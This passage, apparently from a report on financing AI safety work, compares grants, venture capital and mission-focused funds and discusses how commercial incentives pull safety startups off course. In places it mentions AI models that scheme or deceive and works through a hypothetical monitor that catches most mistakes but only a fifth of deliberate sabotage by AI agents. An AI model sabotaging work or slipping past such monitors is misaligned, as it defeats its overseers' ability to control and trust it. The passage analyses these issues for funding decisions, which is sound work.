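| Investor, revenue and safety loosely related | 0.2 | 0.35 | 24% |
| Grantmaker with noisy judgement | 0.5 | 0.88 | 60% |
| Investor, revenue and safety closely related | 0.6 | 1.05 | 74% |

An investor who ignores safety can therefore choose better than a grantmaker who cares only about safety, if r is above 0.5. But investors also have to guess which startups will earn revenue. If their guesses correlate at 0.7 with real revenue prospects, and their mistakes are unrelated to safety, an r of 0.6 shrinks to 0.42 and the average falls to 0.74, below the grantmaker's.

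I don't know of any measurement of r. It is probably fairly high in computer security and close to zero in theoretical work, which has no buyers. The grantmaker's 0.5 is also made up. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, describes getting opposite verdicts on the same startup idea from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month later. Even fairly good judges will often disagree. If two judges' verdicts each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and their mistakes are unrelated, the verdicts have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other.

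The model also ignores the amount of money. Say there are 1,000 proposals, and grantmakers can afford 100 of them while investors can afford 300. With r at 0.2, the investors' 300 projects are on average only 0.23 units better than the average proposal. Which portfolio does more good then depends on what the average proposal is worth:

- If it is worth nothing, the grantmakers' projects add up to 88 units and the investors' to 70.
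- If it is worth one unit, the totals are 188 and 370.
- If it does half a unit of harm, the grantmakers still achieve 38 units, while the investors do 80 units of damage.

The size of the venture capital market is a good argument for equity only if the average safety startup does some good. People in the field disagree about whether it does. One commenter on the Coordinal founder's post was confident that the median startup idea that somebody believes is good for safety is actually bad for it. The commenter later limited this claim to companies that build general frontier AI, and thought that narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up AGI were probably beneficial.

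Extreme outcomes are a more serious omission. If one research programme in a thousand does more good than the rest together, the last column of the table matters more than the average. The relation between revenue and safety may also reverse for the most successful startups. Oliver Habryka, who launched the grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons, argued in the same discussion that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the harmful ones are mostly bets on very powerful AI or on faster AI research. But people who worry about AI safety expect those technologies sooner than other people do, which gives them a commercial advantage in those areas. If Habryka is right, revenue prospects could be a decent guide to the safety value of most safety startups but a terrible one for the few that become enormous.

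### What venture investors overlook

Finance professors Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda reviewed the economics research on venture capital in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020). They credit venture capital with some of the world's most influential companies but raise three concerns: only a very narrow band of technologies meets the requirements of institutional venture investors, a fairly small number of investors hold much of the capital and so shape the direction of technological change, and venture firms have become less strict about corporate governance. A weak board could let founders either keep to an unprofitable mission or drop it.

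Investors who rely on past data may further narrow the range of work that gets funded. HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* describes research by Maxime Bonelli on venture firms that use AI to screen startups. Bonelli compared each startup's business description with those of earlier venture-backed companies in its industry. Firms that adopted AI got better at picking startups that survived and raised more money, but only among startups that resembled earlier ones. They also became less likely to fund companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

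To test whether AI caused the change, Bonelli used the launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made it much cheaper to start certain kinds of software company. Investors in those industries suddenly had more startups to screen, which gave them more reason to automate. The finding applies to screening with AI, not to venture capital in general, and a highly cited patent doesn't necessarily benefit society. Still, an algorithm screening a startup that works on detecting scheming by AI models would have very few earlier companies to learn from.

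*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), an essay from the consultancy AE Studio, argues instead that more startups could widen the range of safety research by leading more people to try neglected approaches. Existing organisations may be too hesitant to spend heavily on unusual experiments, whereas investors can fund many projects that will probably fail if the few successes bring large rewards. The essay's suggestions include brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer.

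The essay acknowledges that its plan depends partly on whether startup funding makes founders spread out or crowd into the same fashionable ideas. Founders also concentrate on whatever investors pay attention to, so the plan needs investors who will wait for ambitious research to finish. AE Studio wanted to build such a group, which implies that ordinary investors might not be patient enough. It also gave several answers to the worry that customers will favour methods that work only on current models. For example, companies can improve on today's rather poor methods without solving the whole problem, and a method that visibly stops working as models grow may convince more people than a theoretical argument would.

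Readers of the essay raised problems it hadn't addressed. One had seen several startups fail because of gaps between the founders' personal goals, a business plan they meant to work out later, and their duties to investors. The same reader worried that founders take on as much risk as their investors do without having a portfolio to spread it over. Another expected that large AI companies would be desperate to buy alignment expertise within three to five years, which would make selling the startup the most likely way for founders and investors to get rich. That prospect gives a company a reason not to publish its discoveries, even if it chooses its research very well.

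### How companies get pulled sideways

Hobbhahn uses the phrase "getting pulled sideways" in *The case for AGI safety products* for what happens when founders start with good intentions and commercial incentives draw them into less useful work. There are three examples:

- A company sells safety evaluations to AI labs. The labs also want capability evaluations and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises and improves), and these are more profitable.
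- A company builds safety monitors, finds that customers will pay more to use them for analysing what models can do, and shifts its staff to that.
- A company makes safety tools for AI labs, finds that the labs are too small a market, and ends up selling other businesses products that won't help with more powerful systems.

In each case the company can keep its staff, its name and most of its language about safety, which makes the change hard to notice from inside. Motivated reasoning makes it harder because, as Hobbhahn observes, there is nearly always some argument that giving up safety progress for profit will be better in the long run. The company might argue that training environments will help it grow and so increase its safety budget, or that monitors for ordinary failures will teach the team to build better monitors for dangerous ones.

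These arguments are sometimes correct. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on safety work, then adds training environments and grows until it spends $10 million a year in total. Its safety spending rises to $3 million if 30% of the new budget goes to safety, but falls to $1 million if only 10% does. These figures exclude any harm from making models more capable. The founders will learn the actual share only after they have hired people to build the environments. An investor could ask them to write down the share they expect before they hire, so that everyone can check it a year later.

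A company can also drift away from safety through a series of small decisions, none of which looks like a betrayal. If each of five decisions preserves 80% of the company's relevance to safety, only about a third remains.

One reader of Hobbhahn's essay thought that safety founders should worry less about this and pivot more. Many successful startups end up selling something other than what they first planned. On this view, founders should start with any product people want, then build the safety product later with far more money and staff. But at an annual safety discount rate of 20%, a product that comes two years later does about 30% less good. By then, the investors and employees who joined for the first product may also see no reason to build the second. I think the advice suits a team whose first product uses the skills that its safety product will need.

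### Evidence from university research

The best evidence that a change of funder can change a researcher's work comes from American universities. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grant records from 22 universities to patents, publications and tax data for 2001 to 2017. It identified temporary cuts of at least 40% in federal funding for narrow fields, such as cardiovascular disease, and compared researchers in those fields, before and after the cuts, with researchers in fields without such cuts.

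After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% less, and the missing papers were mostly more basic and more cited. The researchers' chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality, and more of them belonged to private companies. In fields with any private funding, the amount researchers received from private sources rose by 29%. Because Babina and colleagues followed the same people over time, the results can't simply reflect companies choosing researchers who were already more commercial.

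Some of the change may just reflect the 14% fall in researchers' total funding. Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of it, because federal grants usually leave researchers free to use their results, while corporate sponsors claim broad rights to them. When a private company owned a patent, that company had paid for the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

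Researchers in the affected fields became less likely to found high-tech startups, by about 80% of the average rate. The private money in this study came from corporate sponsors, though, and venture capital might have different effects. If an AI lab pays an outside team for safety research, a donor who wants open research has good reason to care about who the contract allows to publish and use the results.

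### Customers' motives and donors' information

Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks companies distort their founders' aims massively and nonprofits only slightly. A nonprofit has to please its donors, who usually want to improve the world, so it moves towards what they judge useful. A company has to please customers, who mostly want their own lives to be better right away. Woods advises founders to try a nonprofit first, and sees a company as the main option for people whose work is expensive and who have failed to convince the few funders able to pay for it.

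Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes see more danger in research that customers never test. In their essay for BlueDot Impact, they argue that a grant-funded organisation can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis, without showing that its work helps anyone who would use it. A company that makes something useless soon runs short of revenue, and others can learn from its failure. Mawby and Landes also describe mission drift as often "a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was bad.

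Woods mainly compares what donors and customers want, while Mawby and Landes compare what each group finds out. Both can be right, because a donor may have excellent aims but almost no information about whether a project is working, while a customer with narrow aims finds out within a week whether the software does its job. Someone who funds bed nets can check malaria rates afterwards, but someone who funds AI safety research can't measure how many catastrophes a paper prevented.

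But sales give useful feedback only on problems that customers can see, much as the monitor in the last section caught mistakes but missed sabotage. Mawby and Landes therefore have a good case for most security products. But a product meant to catch deception by future models could sell well for years and then fail the first time it was needed. A bankruptcy also doesn't prove that the research was wrong, since the work may have been valuable to people who weren't paying for it.

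Grantmakers can also arrange better feedback without customers. They can pay a second team to repeat an important experiment, or hide a flaw in a model and see which methods find it. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly funds academic research, is running an interpretability competition between red teams and blue teams, according to Manifund. Such a contest can expose a failing method long before its supporters would have given up on it.

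### The biases of grantmakers

Grantmakers can narrow a field too, especially when there are few of them. Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money from the 13 funders in Manifund's figures in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026, by the same figures. The other funders are less independent than they appear, because Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, as does Tallinn.

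*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) compares this to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. This is also drift, and it can happen without Coefficient asking for anything. If no other donor can replace Coefficient as an organisation's main funder, one programme officer's blind spot can become a gap in the whole field. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small fund, so he has an interest in donors spreading their money, as the essay acknowledges.

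Adding grantmakers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the selection model, a single grantmaker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true safety value. Averaging the scores of four such grantmakers raises the correlation to 0.76 if their errors are unrelated. If they share half of the variance in their errors because they talk to the same people and read the same forums, the correlation rises only to 0.59. With that much shared error, even an unlimited number of grantmakers would reach only 0.63, the same as two grantmakers with unrelated errors.

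Averaging isn't always the aim, however, because an unusual project needs only one enthusiastic funder. If each of ten independent funders has a 10% chance of seeing its value, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. The same is true of a harmful project that each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking for a good one. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Lewars considers it a serious objection. Lewars proposes a handful of large, professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who compare notes. Venture capital has many more independent investors, so it is more likely to fund both strange ideas and dangerous ones.

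Grantmakers also shape agendas before anyone applies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, comes with a list of initiatives that Coefficient wants to fund, at anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient considers it part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist. The list is at least public, so people can argue with it, whereas founders may have to guess what investors want by looking at the companies they have backed before.

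The list is partly a response to a shortage of applicants. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient writes that perhaps most activities that would help with advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders get no promising applications. One example is developing policy in important countries that the field has neglected. A gap in the field is therefore weak evidence that grantmakers dislike a subject. There may simply be nobody suitable offering to work on it, in which case investors would have nothing to fund either.

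Researchers' own incentives narrow the field further. Mawby and Landes mention the desire to publish high-profile conference papers and to please grantmakers. Grantmakers can easily count papers, so a team that wants its grant renewed may choose a project that yields a new result before the next conference deadline. It will be less inclined to spend a year checking another team's result or maintaining software that other researchers depend on. An unrestricted multi-year grant would relieve some of this pressure, but it would also let a mistaken project run longer.

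Funders can use small experiments to look beyond established tastes without spending much. *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends bounties, contests and incubators for new research agendas, and argues that most smart people are outside the field. The Corrigibility Research Fund, for instance, pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them. Manifund reports that the fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Funders who award such prizes don't have to predict which ideas will succeed, but researchers must be able to afford to work unpaid until the prize is awarded.

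### What nobody has measured

There seems to be no direct evidence on how much venture money changes AI safety agendas compared with grants. A good study would record each team's plans before it raised money, then follow its work for several years. It would have to include teams that closed, because otherwise the effect of some teams closing would look like teams changing their agendas, as it did among the 100 invented companies. It would also need comparable teams with different funders, because founders who change their agenda after taking venture money might have done the same on grants.

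Public records are still too incomplete to show how funders shape research agendas. Manifund notes that Coefficient's grants database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Manifund's own database itemises only 9% of the $47 million that Manifund estimates the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given away. Startups rarely publish the plans they showed to investors.

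Funding rounds with many applicants are a useful place to study how funders shape research agendas. In grantmaking.ai's first round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but only 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. A researcher could follow the funded and unfunded teams to see which found other grants, which became companies and which gave up, and compare what they worked on with what they had proposed.

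## Mission-focused funds and how they screen companies

An investor who chooses startups by their revenue prospects improves AI safety only to the extent that revenue and safety benefits happen to coincide. Mission-focused funds try to do better by adding a mission screen, which is a test of whether a company serves the fund's purpose. These funds also want to make money, so a startup must pass an ordinary financial test as well.

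Few ordinary venture firms could run such a screen today. UK Private Capital (2026), the British investors' trade body, cites a Reframe Venture survey in which 73% of venture capitalists expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and fewer than half looked at responsible AI before investing. The survey had 56 respondents, and people who answer questions about responsible AI probably care about it more than most investors do.

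### What a mission screen has to decide

A fund that wants to reduce severe risks from AI has to judge four things about a company:

- whether its main work is meant to reduce those risks, or whether "safety" is mostly a selling point
- how much the product would reduce them if the company succeeded
- whether success would also make AI more capable or speed up its use, and how much harm that would do
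- whether the founders will keep to the purpose when something else pays better

Funds can usually tell a company's purpose from its plan. The company's effect on risk is much harder to judge because it depends on AI systems that don't exist yet, and the only evidence of the founders' commitment is what they have done so far. A company can also do well on most of these criteria and still be a bad investment for the mission. For example, sincere founders with an excellent test for deception in AI models may do more harm than good if they fund it by selling training environments that make models more capable.

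A fund can judge a company's effect on risk by starting from a particular threat. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact uses this method with would-be founders at MATS, a Berkeley fellowship that trains people for AI safety work. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, the founders work through scenarios, choose one threat, and look for the interventions that would do most against it and suit their skills. A fund could ask applicants to lay out the same steps. Most funds instead publish a list of product categories, which is easier to apply but gives little indication of whether a given product would prevent any harm.

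### Safe AI Fund

Geoff Ralston, president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022, founded Safe AI Fund to back young companies that make AI safer or more secure. In the Transformer opinion essay mentioned earlier, he argues that safety must be profitable because it "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". He points out that billions of passengers board planes without a second thought because flying has become so safe, and that a $300 billion cybersecurity industry lets other businesses operate online. He argues that AI companies will need the same kind of trust, so investors can make money from whatever creates it.

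Cybersecurity is the better comparison, because its customers bear much of the harm from an attack and so have a reason to pay for protection. Aviation supports the claim that safety creates trust. But much of aviation's safety came from public accident investigators and mandatory rules, so it doesn't show that startups will supply safety without them.

Ralston concedes much of this. The essay lists misaligned systems, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and the loss of a shared reality as dangers that markets are unlikely to fix, and Ralston calls for public investment, international cooperation and sustained research on all three. So even the fund's founder doesn't expect companies like those in its portfolio to solve misalignment, the problem that worries many AI safety donors most.

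The fund has supported some of that research too. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists Safe AI Fund and Halcyon Futures among the first backers of the Alignment Project, a grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025. Total funding has since reached £27 million. More than 800 teams applied in the first round and 60 won grants, many for work in mathematics, learning theory and economics that has no obvious customer. AISI gives a separate figure only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, so the venture funds' share could be small.

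McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund's standard offer is $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, which buys about 1% of the company. Founders also get weekly office hours with Ralston, coaching for their Y Combinator application and introductions to other investors. Ralston declined to tell McKay the fund's size, its backers or how many companies it would support.

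A $100,000 cheque might pay two founders for half a year, so the advice could easily matter more than the money. If Ralston's coaching gets a safety company into Y Combinator, that company probably displaces a startup unrelated to safety, which does the mission very little harm.

In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston invites any company "related to AI safety and / or security" and says the fund is open to different domains but very selective about people and ideas. The examples include better information security, interpretability tools, early warning of new pathogens, superhuman forecasting, and tools for negotiating trade deals and treaties. Some of these could help a great deal in a crisis, but a superhuman forecaster would also be useful to an AI company planning its next model or a government planning a war, and the published criteria don't cover how the fund weighs such uses.

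Three of its investments differ a lot in how they might reduce severe risks:

- Lucid Computing provides cryptographic proof of where an AI model is running, which could help governments verify an agreement on AI chips.
- AI Underwriting Company sells the standard, audit and insurance described in an earlier section.
- Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses from attacks as they happen.

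Lucid's method, like other hardware checks, should also work well on more capable systems. Chimera mainly protects its own customers, and many other investors already fund products like that. The case for Chimera as a safety investment would be stronger if attackers often used small businesses to reach more important networks, or if hospitals and power grids later adopted its defences.

### Juniper Ventures and assurance infrastructure

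Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in what it calls AI assurance, meaning technology that gives people grounds to trust an AI system, such as tests, audits and access controls. Its founders, Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm, came from business. Fitz co-founded and led Momentum, a company that used AI to help charities engage donors, and sold it in 2025. Esben Kran, who founded the safety research nonprofit Apart Research, supports Juniper's companies as a partner.

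Fitz's investor profile on NFX gives a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million and a typical investment of $500,000, five times Safe AI Fund's cheque. An investment of that size could be a quarter of a $2 million seed round, enough to determine whether the round happens.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund after the two had worked together for six months. That is enough for five typical investments. DNV's business will gain if AI assurance becomes a large industry, so it has reasons to invest beyond the financial return. It may also prefer companies that help its industrial customers, whose main worry is a failure on a ship or in a factory.

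The second fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs. Apollo studies deception in AI models. Alien Labs verifies whether someone online is a human or an AI agent, which would help against impersonation and might make it easier to trace a harmful agent to its owner. Workshop Labs builds private AI systems for people and organisations with sensitive data. Its product could keep personal information from large AI companies, but its link to preventing a catastrophe is much less direct than Apollo's.

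Juniper's categories are wider still. MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, which describes the firm's mentoring for founders, lists 18 categories in six layers. Some are expected, such as evaluations, interpretability, guardrails and insurance. Others include energy, hardware, physical networking, computing power and data, which every AI company needs whether or not it cares about safety.

Networking products can serve the mission by slowing the theft of models. A thief copying a frontier model whose weights (the numbers that define the trained model) take up two terabytes would need just over three minutes at ten gigabytes per second. A device that limits outgoing traffic to ten megabytes per second would stretch that to about 56 hours, giving the security team a fair chance of noticing. Energy products are harder to connect to the mission, but a tamper-proof power meter could help inspectors tell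 whether a data centre is conducting a forbidden training run.

But these categories also cover companies that sell faster network cables or cheaper electricity to data centres, and such companies would mostly help AI developers train larger models. Juniper therefore can't screen companies by category alone. It would need to ask whether the product gives somebody a new way to check, limit or protect an AI system. If the product doesn't, the fund is investing in ordinary AI infrastructure.

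### How large the market might be

Juniper has also published a market study, the *AI Assurance Tech Report*, to argue that assurance can become a large industry. Juniper has a financial interest in this forecast, since its portfolio companies are worth more if other investors believe in the market. The forecast may also do some good, because researchers are more likely to found companies if they expect customers.

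Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects the market for securing AI to reach $4.8 billion in 2027, less than 2% of the $300 billion that Ralston gives for cybersecurity. That market is still large enough for some successful companies. If investors value a company at seven to ten times its revenue, roughly as they did Alice, it needs sales of $100–140 million a year, or 2–3% of the market, to be worth $1 billion.

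Estimates of the UK market depend heavily on what counts as AI assurance. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) cites a government estimate that 524 firms in the UK sell AI assurance and together bring in just over £1 billion a year, an average of about £2 million each. Only 84 of them specialise in it. The same government report projects a sixfold rise to £6.5 billion by 2035, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*. The report covers checks on fairness, transparency and privacy, so its forecast, even if it is right, doesn't measure how much customers will spend on detecting models that scheme.

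### Halcyon Futures

Halcyon Futures started as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund. Its founder, Mike McCormick, had been a partner at a large venture firm and considered investment "this really narrow tool" for a global problem that also needed policy work, research and public communication. In the *Mike McCormick* episode of The Delphi Podcast, he describes the nonprofit as something like the fund's support team, because it already knows the labs, researchers, lawmakers and likely customers.

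Halcyon's stated fields are AI safety, biosecurity and critical cybersecurity. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists more specific areas, including AI control, screening of DNA orders, and protection of model weights. The cybersecurity examples are mostly about AI-driven attacks and vital infrastructure, so "critical" narrows that field a little.

Halcyon also tries to back projects that would be good to have whatever one's view of how fast or how centralised AI development should be. At a retreat, about 20 leaders in AI and AI security placed themselves on a floor plan according to their views on those two questions. Halcyon takes this approach because McCormick's own position on that map changes. It is a sensible response to deep disagreement, and it favours work such as vaccines and pathogen detection, which hardly anybody in those debates would oppose.

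The rule is harder to apply to one of Halcyon's own investments, an unnamed company that builds very large computing clusters secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services. If AI companies would have built the same clusters anyway with weaker protection, the investment makes theft harder. If the company adds a gigawatt of computing power that nobody else would have built, it also speeds up AI development, and people who want a slowdown would object to it however good its security.

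McCormick puts most weight on founders. One sign of commitment is a sacrifice, such as leaving an easy, well-paid career for this work. Another is an interest in how the company is governed, for instance in becoming a public benefit corporation or appointing independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences. Both are better evidence than a mission statement because they require founders to give something up. But walking away from a salary is easier for a founder who has already sold a company, so it may show less commitment than it would in a young researcher.

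McCormick hesitates to discuss the fund's thesis in public because good founders can work out what investors want to hear and imitate it. Applicants can game any mission screen this way. Publishing the screen lets donors check the fund's reasoning but also shows applicants what to say. A fund could avoid this problem by publishing only its questions about the product, since engineers can test the answers, and keeping private how it judges character.

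### Mythos, Lionheart and the angel investors

Mythos Ventures started with a $14 million fund whose backers include Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment company. It looks for companies that are "AGI-proof", meaning that much more capable AI won't predictably make their business obsolete. They should also offer at least a tenfold improvement over their rivals and benefit society, for instance by making civilisation more resilient to catastrophes. Mythos also commits to analysing risks before it invests. PL Network says it invests $100,000 to $2 million in pre-seed and seed rounds.

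The AGI-proof test is similar to the transfer question, but it concerns commercial survival. A tool that detects deception in today's models but fails on the next generation will lose its customers as well as its safety value. But a business can easily survive AGI without making it safer. The first companies Mythos named were Elicit, which builds an AI research assistant, Monumental, which carves stone with robots, and ValueBase, which estimates property values to make a land tax possible. Elicit has the clearest link to AI safety because it could help researchers reason better, though that would include researchers who build more capable AI.

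Lionheart Ventures describes its purpose as the wise development of transformative technologies. *Lionheart Ventures*, an internship notice from St Anne's College, Oxford, lists the effects of AI on society, mental health technology and risks to civilisation as relevant interests. The fund's portfolio is similarly broad. F4 Fund lists Gray Swan, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, alongside shared e-scooters, an astrology app and psychedelic care. A donor who gives Lionheart $1 million for AI safety should therefore ask how much of it will go to companies like Gray Swan. If a quarter does, the donor has in effect invested only $250,000 in AI safety.

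Funds with very broad purposes can also back companies that speed up AI. *Investing in founders that push the internet* describes Mozilla Ventures' aim as pushing the tech industry in a better direction. The fund's news page features Adaption's AutoScientist, a product that helps models learn new capabilities quickly. That may be good for competition among AI companies, which Mozilla cares about, but a donor worried about the pace of AI development would probably see it as a drawback.

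Angel investors, who invest their own money, can join the AI Safety Seed Funding Network to meet founders. They owe nobody a return and can back a strange idea without convincing a committee. But a network of angels has no common screen, so one member may fund a company that the others rejected as harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo have a joint fund, the Anthology Fund, which includes trust and safety tools among its five areas. A testing company that accepts its money will have an AI lab's partner among its owners, which may make customers doubt its independence.

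### Programmes for founders

Some programmes help people start companies that are still too early for a fund to consider. Seldon Lab, which Kran also founded, runs a 12-week course in San Francisco for very young companies in AI safety and assurance. Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme looks for defensive technology, and 5050, from the venture firm Fifty Years, helps scientists and engineers become founders. "Defensive" is a loose category that could include medical diagnostics, which have little effect on AI risk, and even autonomous weapons.

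Catalyze Impact incubates new AI safety organisations without requiring them to become companies. Its cohort included Luthien, which wants to make AI control usable in practice as fast as possible, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks. Another member, Wiser Human, expected to become a nonprofit but was still considering a for-profit form. This flexibility is useful because a team that has already promised shares to an investor can't easily switch to grants if it finds that its work has no customers.

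In 2026, MATS opened a 12-week track for founders that can be extended by 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, fellows in that autumn's cohort receive $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing and meals. Three months at those rates cost $39,000 before housing and meals, much less than a Safe AI Fund investment, and fellows can use the time to find out whether an idea is bad. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* attributes the track to a shortage of managers and describes available money as growing faster than organisations can use it. If that is right, another good founder would add more than another mission fund.

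### The published screens compared

The table covers the four funds with the clearest published terms. None of them seems to publish a numerical target for its returns.

| | Safe AI Fund | Juniper Ventures | Halcyon Futures | Mythos Ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Safety can be profitable and helps people adopt AI | AI needs an assurance industry | Committed, experienced founders should work on AI security and resilience | Startups should survive AGI and benefit society |
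| Usual investment | $100,000 | $100,000–1.5 million | Up to $5 million, sometimes more | $100,000–2 million |
| Stage | Before or at the seed round | Early | Usually the first or second round | Pre-seed and seed |
| Return sought | Venture returns | No public target | Investors hope for a return | Outsize returns |
| Published screen | Anything related to AI safety or security | 18 categories of infrastructure | Three fields, plus costly choices and governance | Three qualities, plus a risk analysis |
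| Impact reporting | Names of companies | Names of companies and a market study | Organisations started and money they raised | Names of companies |

Two hypothetical companies show how much these screens leave undecided. One sells a monitor that watches AI agents and blocks harmful actions. Its customers trust their agents more and run 50% more of them. The other sells general security software that keeps intruders out of company networks.

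The monitoring company would fit all four screens. It makes deployment safer, which is Safe AI Fund's stated aim. Juniper lists guardrails and observability, Halcyon lists AI control, and Mythos would probably regard the company as beneficial if it could survive competition from more capable AI. Only Mythos mentions a risk analysis, so only its published process clearly makes someone responsible for asking about the extra agents.

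That question can change the answer. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of careless mistakes and 20% of deliberate sabotage, as in the earlier example. With 1.5 times as many agents, the number of mistakes that get through falls to 1.5 × 5%, or 7.5% of what it was. The amount of sabotage that gets through rises to 1.5 × 80%, or 120% of what it was. For any kind of failure, the monitor reduces the total only if:

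growth in use × (1 − share caught) < 1

With the monitor, customers could run almost 20 times as many agents before mistakes became more common than without it. But sabotage would become more common if they increased the number of agents by more than 25%. This would not show up in revenue, because customers would be delighted by the fall in mistakes.

The sum isn't a complete case against the monitor. Catching even a fifth of the sabotage might alert developers to a problem they would otherwise have missed, and they could fix the model for everyone. Businesses may also deploy the extra agents within a year anyway. But a fund that takes its mission seriously needs an estimate of both numbers. Before investing, it could require the company to test its monitor on planted sabotage.

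Safe AI Fund and Juniper could both accept a general security software company as it is, since Safe AI Fund names information security first among the things it would like to see and Juniper lists security as a category. Halcyon emphasizes critical systems, so it has reason to ask who the customers are. Mythos would want a tenfold improvement and might doubt that the software could compete with what a rival with AGI would build.

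If only five of the company's 1,000 customers are AI labs, data centres or power grids, most of its growth will come from customers whose security hardly affects catastrophic risk. A fund could invest on condition that the company sells to a few labs early, perhaps at a loss. Without such a plan, the company would be a better fit for ordinary investors, who already back many cybersecurity companies and would probably supply the money anyway.

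### Which funds show that their money mattered

Halcyon comes closest to publishing evidence of additionality. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that Halcyon had started 16 organisations and companies in two years and helped them raise about a quarter of a billion dollars. A later Founder Lodge profile gives more than 20 organisations and over $300 million. These totals show that the organisations persuaded other funders, but not how they would have fared without Halcyon.

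Halcyon's career grants are better evidence of its influence. Eric Ho was still running another company when Halcyon offered Ho a grant to leave and asked whether Ho would quit if a colleague got one too. Ho said yes, and the two founded Goodfire. Halcyon also made a career grant to Rune Kvist before investing in AI Underwriting Company. Investors can rarely point to a decision as specific as Ho's that followed from their money. But the account comes from Halcyon, and Ho had been worrying about AI for some time and might have left a few months later anyway.

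The grants came before there was any company to invest in, so this evidence supports grants at least as much as equity. McCormick also says Halcyon gave no grant to most of the people it worked with. Many were already rich or could change careers quickly, and wanted to meet people like themselves. Brest and Born would call this a nonmonetary benefit. Only a quarter to a third of the fund's investments came through this route. The rest were in companies Halcyon met when they were raising money in the usual way, and the case for additionality there has to rest on something else.

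Safe AI Fund, Juniper, Mythos and Lionheart don't seem to publish comparable evidence. Naming good companies isn't enough evidence, especially when several funds can name the same one. Safe AI Fund and Halcyon both invested in AI Underwriting Company, as did well-known conventional investors, and Juniper mentions it as an example of the companies its founders would join. If Safe AI Fund put its usual $100,000 into the company's $15 million seed financing, it supplied less than 1% of the money. That investment almost certainly made no difference, though Ralston's advice may have.

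Even more organizations may have helped Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in a recruitment post by MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists a grant to Apollo for monitors that detect scheming. Fellowships and grants had already paid for some of the riskiest years by the time Juniper invested, so Juniper may have helped Apollo grow faster but can't take much credit for its existence. MATS reports that around a tenth of its 446 fellows have co-founded AI safety startups, including Workshop Labs.

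Funds could easily collect much better evidence about whether their money matters. Before each investment, a manager could write down what other offers the founders had and what they would do if the fund declined. A year later, the manager could check what happened to the companies the fund had turned down. If most of them raised the same amount elsewhere, the fund's money probably matters less than its managers think.

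McCormick's experience suggests founders' own accounts won't be enough. One founder insisted every week for six weeks that the round would close the following week. McCormick also complains about founders who arrive with three offers and a 48-hour deadline. For a fund that cares about additionality, the three offers are a better reason to decline than the deadline, unless the fund can provide something the other investors can't.

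### What duties to investors allow

A venture fund manager has a legal duty to serve the fund's investors, and the fund's agreement with them sets out much of what that duty involves. If the agreement limits the fund to AI assurance, the manager can turn down a more profitable games company without wronging anyone. But if investors joined expecting the manager to seek the best return within that field, it is harder to justify passing over one assurance company for a less profitable one that would do more good.

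Investors' public commitments often reflect this limit. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, which several other firms have also adopted, commits firms to avoiding companies that would undermine the security of free societies, but only "consistent with our fiduciary duties". Paladin explains that it expects investors to like maximising their returns while keeping the technology out of adversaries' hands. These terms allow a fund to exclude companies, but make it hard for the fund to give up money to improve one.

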